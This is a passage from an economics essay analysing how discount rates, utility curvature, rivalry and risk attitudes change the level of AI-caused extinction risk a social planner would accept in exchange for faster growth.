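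In the AI gamble, a nuclear war that AI might prevent fails the first condition. An asteroid that nobody can deflect meets it, but fails the second if AI has helped people settle on other planets, because some of them would survive the impact. An event meets both conditions if AI could neither cause nor prevent it and it would end everything in either future. There may not be many such events if AI is as powerful as these models assume.

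Philosophers such as Derek Parfit and John Broome would rather list every outcome with its own probability than hide some of them in a discount rate. Mintz-Woo replies that a rate saves the analyst from having to value events like extinction, since such events affect every option equally. That advantage disappears here because only the gamble carries the extinction risk, so the planner has to value extinction anyway.

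In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner suggest that if society fears extinction more than its probability warrants, the extra fear simply adds to ρ. This works for a constant background hazard but not for the one-off risk, δ. A planner who counts every percentage point of δ double should have half the usual cutoff. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1%, the cutoff should therefore fall from 3.5% to about 1.8%, but doubling ρ raises it to 4.9%.

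### Private and social rates

People may discount their own future without wanting the government to discount later generations. A planner can respect both wishes by using a private rate within each life and a separate social rate between people born at different times. Suppose that people have a private time preference of 2% and a 1% yearly chance of dying, that births keep the population constant, and that the planner discounts each later generation by only 0.1% for every year that passes before its birth. For 10% growth instead of 2%:

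| Who decides | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person, only for themselves (3%) | 29% | 5.5% |
| A planner with both rates | 75% | 0.8% |
| A planner who discounts everything at 0.1% | 75% | 0.5% |

The social discount rate largely determines the result, because almost everyone whose life is at stake has not been born yet. It also makes the planner disagree with the people alive now about which risks to take, and the curvature of utility determines who accepts more risk. With logarithmic utility, the planner would take a 50% risk that each living person would refuse, while with γ = 2 the planner would forbid a 3% risk that each of them would accept.

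In a few centuries' time, a planner who keeps these two rates would give the current wellbeing of a 60-year-old only about a third of the weight of a newborn's, because the 60-year-old's wellbeing has been discounted at the private rate for 60 years. In *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (2023), the economist Maya Eden starts from this connection between discounting and the treatment of age groups, and argues that views about redistribution between old and young can guide the choice of a social rate. Anyone who finds it unacceptable to give old people so little weight has to raise the social rate or overrule people's impatience about their own lives.

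### A few leaders

No such planner exists. If a few political leaders or heads of AI companies decide instead, as Growiec and Prettner expect, their discount rates may be as unusual as their appetite for risk. A leader who cares only about their own life, expects to live another 25 years and has time preference of 1% discounts at 5%. This leader may accept more or less risk than a planner with ρ = 1%, depending on the utility function. For 10% growth, the leader would accept a risk of up to 20% with logarithmic utility, while the planner would accept up to 50%. With γ = 2, the leader would accept up to 5.7% and the planner up to 3.5%.

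Leaders can also expect to gain more from success than other people do. If success made the same leader ten times richer overnight, on top of the faster growth, the cutoff would rise from 20% to 38% with logarithmic utility and from 5.7% to 9.8% with γ = 2. This personal gain is immediate, so it appeals even to a leader who hardly cares about the future. A longer life would also tempt leaders, especially old ones.

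### Rivals

In many models of repeated conflict, patience helps rivals cooperate, since each has more to lose from future retaliation. Stergios Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos (1996), and later Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), found that patience can instead make conflict more likely when winning now brings lasting gains.

In a simple example, two countries share a yearly income of 1. In peace, each gets half and spends 0.05 a year on weapons to deter the other, so peace is worth 0.45/ρ to each, where ρ is the discount rate. A war would cost each country 1, and the winner would take all later income and need no more weapons. If each country is equally likely to win and utility is linear, war is worth 0.5/ρ − 1 to each. War is therefore worth more than peace when ρ is below 5%, because a patient country gives more weight to the future savings on weapons.

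If the war also carries a one-off chance of killing everyone, the countries prefer war as long as this chance is below 0.1 − 2ρ. This threshold is 6% at ρ = 2% and approaches 10%, the share of income they spend on weapons, as ρ falls to zero. As in the logarithmic model of the AI gamble, a patient decision-maker accepts a greater immediate risk for a lasting gain.

The parallel holds only if the gain lasts. With bounded utility, the advantage from faster growth fades, but power over a rival might last. A government that expected to dominate others permanently could become more willing to gamble as it became more patient, even if it cared little about extra wealth.

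Extinction also differs from an ordinary war because it leaves no winner, and a race to build AI changes what a country gets by refusing. Suppose that if one country refuses, a rival launches an equally dangerous AI with probability p, and that people in the refusing country, if they survive, keep their ordinary growth. Launching first prevents the rival's launch. The cutoff is then

δ* = 1 − (1 − p)V0/(V1 − pV0)

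| Chance that the rival launches anyway (p) | γ = 1, ρ = 2% | γ = 1, ρ = 0.1% | γ = 2, ρ = 2% | γ = 2, ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 75% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 53% | 86% | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 85% | 97% | 34% | 5.1% |

Rivalry raises every cutoff, but patience still moves the cutoffs in the same direction. Rivalry can have a larger effect than any plausible change in ρ. At γ = 2 and ρ = 2%, two countries that each think the other is 90% likely to launch would both accept a 34% risk of extinction. If each were sure the other would not launch, neither would accept more than 4.9%.

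Patience alone would not give them that assurance. The usual reason patient rivals cooperate is that a cheat can expect punishment later, but nobody is left to punish a cheat after an extinction, and the loser may be unable to after a decisive victory. The countries would need a way to check on each other and prevent a launch.

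## Discounting near zero and doubts about expected utility

With logarithmic utility, the most patient planners accept an extinction risk of almost 80% to raise growth from 2% to 10%. This may mean that patient people have good reason to gamble, or that the model is no longer a sensible guide when ρ is close to zero. The result depends on comparing futures of almost unlimited value and on maximising expected wellbeing however small the chance of survival becomes.

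### Comparing infinite futures

When ρ is exactly zero, any future in which people live well forever has infinite value. V0 and V1 are then both infinite, and the ratio V0/V1 is undefined. Growiec and Prettner call zero discounting an obvious case, because only a future without extinction has infinite value. But that settles the choice only if extinction is certain. A gamble with a 1% chance of an endless future also has infinite expected value, so we cannot rank it below safety on this basis.

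The same problem can arise at positive discount rates. In the cells marked "not defined" in Growiec and Prettner's tables, where γ is 0.7 and ρ is 0.2%, even ordinary growth outpaces discounting, so both futures have infinite value.

One way to avoid the problem is to calculate the cutoff at positive discount rates and take its limit as ρ falls to zero. The limit is 80% with logarithmic utility and zero with bounded utility. This method assumes that a planner who does not discount should act like one who discounts very slightly.

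Another way is to drop discounting, add up wellbeing only until some date T, and then move T further away. With logarithmic utility the cutoff is

δ* = (g1 − g0)T/(2v + g1T)

This is the same cutoff that a discount rate of 2/T gives, so a planner who counts the next 100 years equally and ignores everything later accepts the same risk as one with ρ = 2%. For growth of 10% instead of 2%, with v = 6:

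| Years counted (T) | γ = 0.7 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 36% | 4.8% |
| 200 | 96% | 50% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 71% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 79% | 0.06% |
| Without limit | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The two methods agree for γ = 1 and γ = 2. The horizon method also gives an answer for γ = 0.7, where the discounted totals become infinite before ρ reaches zero. It assumes that a ranking holding for every sufficiently distant horizon also holds for a future with no horizon.

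The answer for bounded utility is more secure than the one for logarithmic utility. With γ = 2, the gamble can add at most 40 units of wellbeing, however long the future lasts, but it puts an infinite amount at risk. The planner should therefore refuse it at any risk above zero, and this conclusion does not require a ratio of infinities. With logarithmic utility, the possible gain and loss are both infinite, so the 80% figure comes entirely from the method used to compare them.

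Even the secure answer, a cutoff of zero, depends on the very distant future. Over a finite horizon, the planner with γ = 2 refuses a one-in-a-million risk only if the horizon is longer than 5.7 million years. In practice, humanity would face some hazard whether or not the planner accepted the risk, and a hazard common to both futures acts as a discount rate. If that hazard were 1 in 870,000 a year, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be about seven in a million instead of zero. The cutoff for logarithmic utility would still be almost exactly 80%.

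### Taking the gamble repeatedly

Suppose a planner can take a gamble that has an even chance of causing extinction and otherwise makes the future 2.1 times as valuable. Accepting raises expected value by 5%. If the same offer is available again after each success, accepting always has a higher expected value than stopping. A plan to accept ten times raises expected value by 63%, but gives humanity only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten gambles.

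Discounting protects the logarithmic planner from this sequence. If each success multiplies the growth rate by 2.1 and v = 6, the planner accepts an even chance of extinction only when growth is already above 60 times ρ. At ρ = 2%, that threshold is 120% a year, so the planner refuses the first round. At ρ = 0.1%, the threshold falls to 6%. A planner who does not discount accepts every round at any positive growth rate.

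A planner with bounded utility rejects the sequence when the prize is consumption. With γ = 2 and v = 6, wellbeing in any year can rise by at most a sixth, so no amount of growth can double the value of the future. But if the prize is time, and each success multiplies humanity's life expectancy by 2.1, a planner who does not discount accepts every round, whatever γ is. Ten successes would raise life expectancy from 1,000 years to 1.7 million, but the chance of winning all ten rounds is again 0.1%.

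A positive discount rate limits this kind of gambling too, because a future of constant wellbeing is worth at most 1/ρ years of that wellbeing. At ρ = 0.1%, the planner accepts an even chance of extinction in exchange for a life expectancy 2.1 times as long only if humanity's yearly risk of extinction already exceeds 2.1%. The total value of the future is therefore bounded only if both the wellbeing in each year and the effective number of years are limited.

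### Recklessness and timidity

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a similar story about one person. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working, then for one that gives 100 years with 99.9% of that chance, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

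Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for comparing risky prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory gives up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses a slightly lower probability of success whatever the increase in the prize.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

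A planner who maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so it makes a planner reckless about consumption, but only for enormous gains. To accept a one-in-a-million chance of survival instead of living at today's standard forever, this planner would need consumption to rise by a factor of 10^2,600,000. Recklessness about time requires much smaller gains. A planner who does not discount would accept the same odds for a future slightly more than a million times as long, such as just over a billion years instead of a thousand.

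Recklessness also conflicts with simple principles of choice. Beckstead and Thomas build a lottery with a 1/2 chance of one prize, a 1/4 chance of a larger one, a 1/8 chance of a still larger one, and so on without end. If the prizes grow fast enough, a reckless planner prefers the lottery to every prize in it, and so would trade whatever they won for a new ticket.

A reckless planner also prefers any chance of an infinite prize to any finite prize. Growiec and Prettner's planner does this when γ is 0.7 and only the fast-growing future has infinite value.

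A ceiling on total value avoids these results but has its own problem. Suppose a timid planner thinks that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. A rescue machine has a 10% chance of starting, and if it starts, it saves 1,000 people. An engineer redesigns it to save 10,000, except that in one of every hundred starts it saves only 999. That seems a clear improvement. After 1,000 such redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. The planner did not prefer that chance to the original machine.

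Timidity can also make a decision depend on things it cannot affect. If total value has a ceiling, happy lives in distant galaxies or in the remote past bring the total closer to it, so anything people do now can add less. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that its happy past was fabricated. A timid planner there might choose to help a few people if the past was terrible rather than help everyone alive if it was good, even though a good past is far more likely.

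Ignoring very small probabilities does not solve the problem either. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a planner who looked at the whole series of even gambles would plan to stop after 16 rounds, because a 17th would take the chance of survival below the threshold. But a planner who decided one round at a time would face a 50% chance of survival each time and would never stop.

This argument does not show that a patient planner should refuse a single gamble. A 20% or 50% chance of survival is not tiny, so someone can reject recklessness and still accept it. But the argument weakens the case for accepting an 80% risk of extinction, because the same reasoning implies that the planner should keep gambling until extinction is nearly certain.

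### Separating attitudes to risk and time

The standard formula uses γ for both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. It also makes the planner neutral about risk to total utility, so a guaranteed future worth 100 units of utility is as good as an even chance of 200 or nothing.

Around 1989, the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, and separately Philippe Weil, developed preferences that use one number for aversion to risk and another for willingness to shift consumption over time. The planner works backwards, at each date replacing the uncertain future with the certain value that would be equally good and then combining that value with present consumption. Greater aversion to risk lowers the certain value but doesn't change how the planner spreads consumption over time when nothing is uncertain.

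A simple version shows the effect on the cutoff. Let a planner value each future as before, but rank gambles by the average of V^(1−a), where a measures aversion to risk over the total. The cutoff becomes

δ* = 1 − (V0/V1)^(1−a)

At a = 0 this is the usual formula. Raising a to 0.5 lowers the cutoff for 10% growth at ρ = 2% from 36% to 20% with logarithmic utility, and from 4.9% to 2.5% with γ = 2. At a of 1 or more, the planner refuses any risk of extinction. Below 1, the cutoff still depends only on V0/V1, so patience moves it in the same direction as before. With a = 0.5, reducing ρ to 0.2% raises the logarithmic cutoff to 47% and lowers the γ = 2 cutoff to 0.5%.

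Other forms of risk aversion can change the direction of the effect. Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, notes that standard models assume people are neutral about risk to the length of their lives. Without pure time preference, people in these models would be indifferent between 40 certain years and an even chance of 20 or 60. Bommier drops this assumption and finds that aversion to such risk can produce impatience. People averse to this risk want to live well while they are young, because this makes a short life less bad, though it makes a long one slightly worse.

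Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, apply this idea to climate change. They compare two planners. The additive planner discounts wellbeing at a constant rate and adds it up, as in the models of the AI gamble. The multiplicative planner has no pure time preference. If X is all the wellbeing that people enjoy before a collapse, this planner values it at

(1 − e^(−εX))/ε

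The constant ε measures the multiplicative planner's aversion to risk over total wellbeing. The value this planner assigns can never exceed 1/ε, so the planner is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. When wellbeing is constant at u and the yearly hazard is h, this planner discounts at h + εu, so a suitable ε makes both planners discount at the same rate.

Bommier and colleagues fit both planners to Nordhaus's climate model, giving the additive planner a time preference of 1.5%. The two planners choose almost the same saving and consumption when they treat the danger of collapse as fixed. Bommier and colleagues then let the danger rise with the stock of greenhouse gases. Tripling the stock from its pre-industrial level adds 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of collapse in the low-risk case and 1 percentage point in the high-risk case. A collapse permanently cuts consumption by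 85% from its initial level.

When the risk is low, the additive planner barely changes course, while the multiplicative planner never lets the stock reach double its pre-industrial level. When the risk is high, the additive planner does not change technology in the first years, while the multiplicative planner immediately gives up about 40% of output to cut emissions. Switching from the additive to the multiplicative planner has about the same effect as making the risk 100 times larger.

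The planners differ so much because they value survival differently. With constant wellbeing, the additive planner treats the future as worth 1/(θ + h) years, where θ is the rate of time preference and h is the annual background danger. The multiplicative planner weighs a reduction in danger as if the future were worth 1/h years. At the study's background danger of 0.001% a year, the additive planner's figure is 67 years and the multiplicative planner's is 100,000, although both discount at the same rate.

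When Bommier and colleagues lower time preference to 0.1% and adjust ε to match, the two planners nearly agree, mostly because the additive planner becomes much more cautious. But they study a continuing hazard, and patience often makes planners stricter about such hazards even with logarithmic utility. Their result therefore does not show how patience affects a one-off risk.

Applying the same two kinds of preference to the AI gamble gives an answer. The table uses logarithmic utility, v = 6, and growth of 10% instead of 2%. The additive planner has time preference of 1.5%, and ε gives the multiplicative planner the same discount rate at today's wellbeing:

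| Yearly extinction risk unrelated to AI | Additive cutoff | Multiplicative cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 41% | 1.4% |
| 0.001% | 42% | 0.014% |

A lower background danger makes both planners more patient. The additive planner then accepts slightly more risk, and the multiplicative planner accepts far less. If humanity is very likely to last a long time, the multiplicative planner already values its future at close to the ceiling of 1/ε, so faster growth can add almost nothing and extinction would destroy nearly all of that value.

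Patience still raises the multiplicative cutoff if it comes from a lower ε. In the bottom row, reducing ε to one fifteenth of its value raises the cutoff from 0.014% to about 0.2%. But lowering ε also makes the planner less averse to risk, so patience alone does not explain the increase.

Observed saving cannot show which planner is more realistic. Bommier (2007) shows that a model with risk aversion over length of life and no time preference can reproduce all the additive model's predictions about behaviour under a given pattern of mortality. The two models' predictions differ radically when mortality changes, as it does in the AI gamble. Evidence on how people value risks to their lives is more useful. *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life* (Bommier and Villeneuve, 2004) finds that the model fits the data better when it includes risk aversion over length of life. That favours the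 multiplicative approach for individuals, though not necessarily for humanity.

### Separate deaths and shared deaths

Jones grants that many people feel a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although the model treats the two alike. Part of that feeling can be explained without any special attitude to risk, because a population can recover from losing 10% of its members. Suppose 10% of people die and births close 2% of the remaining population gap each year. With constant wellbeing, a 10% chance of extinction is then three times as bad as the certain deaths at ρ = 1%, and 21 times as bad at ρ = 0.1%. This does not change the cutoffs, which already include the loss of the whole future if humanity goes extinct.

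Evolution may explain why people fear shared risks even more than this. *Impatience and aggregate risk* (Collins, 2013) compares two large populations in which each person reproduces alone and has an even chance of having no children or two. In one, the outcomes are independent, so about half the people have two children and the population stays roughly constant. In the other, everyone shares the same outcome, so the population either doubles or dies out in each generation. Its expected size never changes, but its chance of surviving ten generations is only 1 in 1,024, as in the ten rounds of gambling.

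The same effect is weaker for milder risks. If each person is equally likely to have one child or two, the population grows by 50% a generation when the outcomes are independent, but typically by only about 41% when everyone shares the same outcome. Natural selection should therefore favour people who are more averse to shared risks than to independent risks with the same odds.

Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, find that shared risks to survival also favour greater impatience. If all risks are separate, evolution selects people who discount at the death rate plus the population growth rate. Shared risks push the discount rate above that sum. According to Collins, the discount rate depends on how fast the population grows between disasters, which is faster than its long-run average.

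This account explains why people might have such attitudes, but not whether a planner should adopt them, which philosophers and economists also disagree about. Bommier and colleagues note that an aversion to risk over the total implies preferring a known number of deaths to a gamble with the same expected number. Several writers defend this preference, but Marc Fleurbaey argues for the opposite one because separate deaths leave some people much worse off than others, while a shared fate does not.

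If a planner does give extinction extra weight, the effect of patience depends on the form it takes. Counting each percentage point of risk double halves every cutoff and leaves the direction unchanged. But the extra loss could also be a fixed amount. Growiec and Prettner mention the loss of human history and heritage, which would be the same size however much the planner cares about the future. The table sets it at 200 years of present wellbeing, for growth of 10% instead of 2%:

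| Discount rate (ρ) | γ = 1, risk counted double | γ = 1, fixed extra loss | γ = 2, risk counted double | γ = 2, fixed extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 25% | 29% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.2% | 36% | 68% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The fixed loss of heritage makes impatient planners far more cautious because it outweighs the little value they place on the future. It hardly matters to very patient planners, who value the future much more. With this loss included and γ = 2, lowering ρ from 5% to 1% raises the acceptable risk, which does not happen when the planner counts the risk double. At still lower rates, greater patience again makes the planner more cautious.
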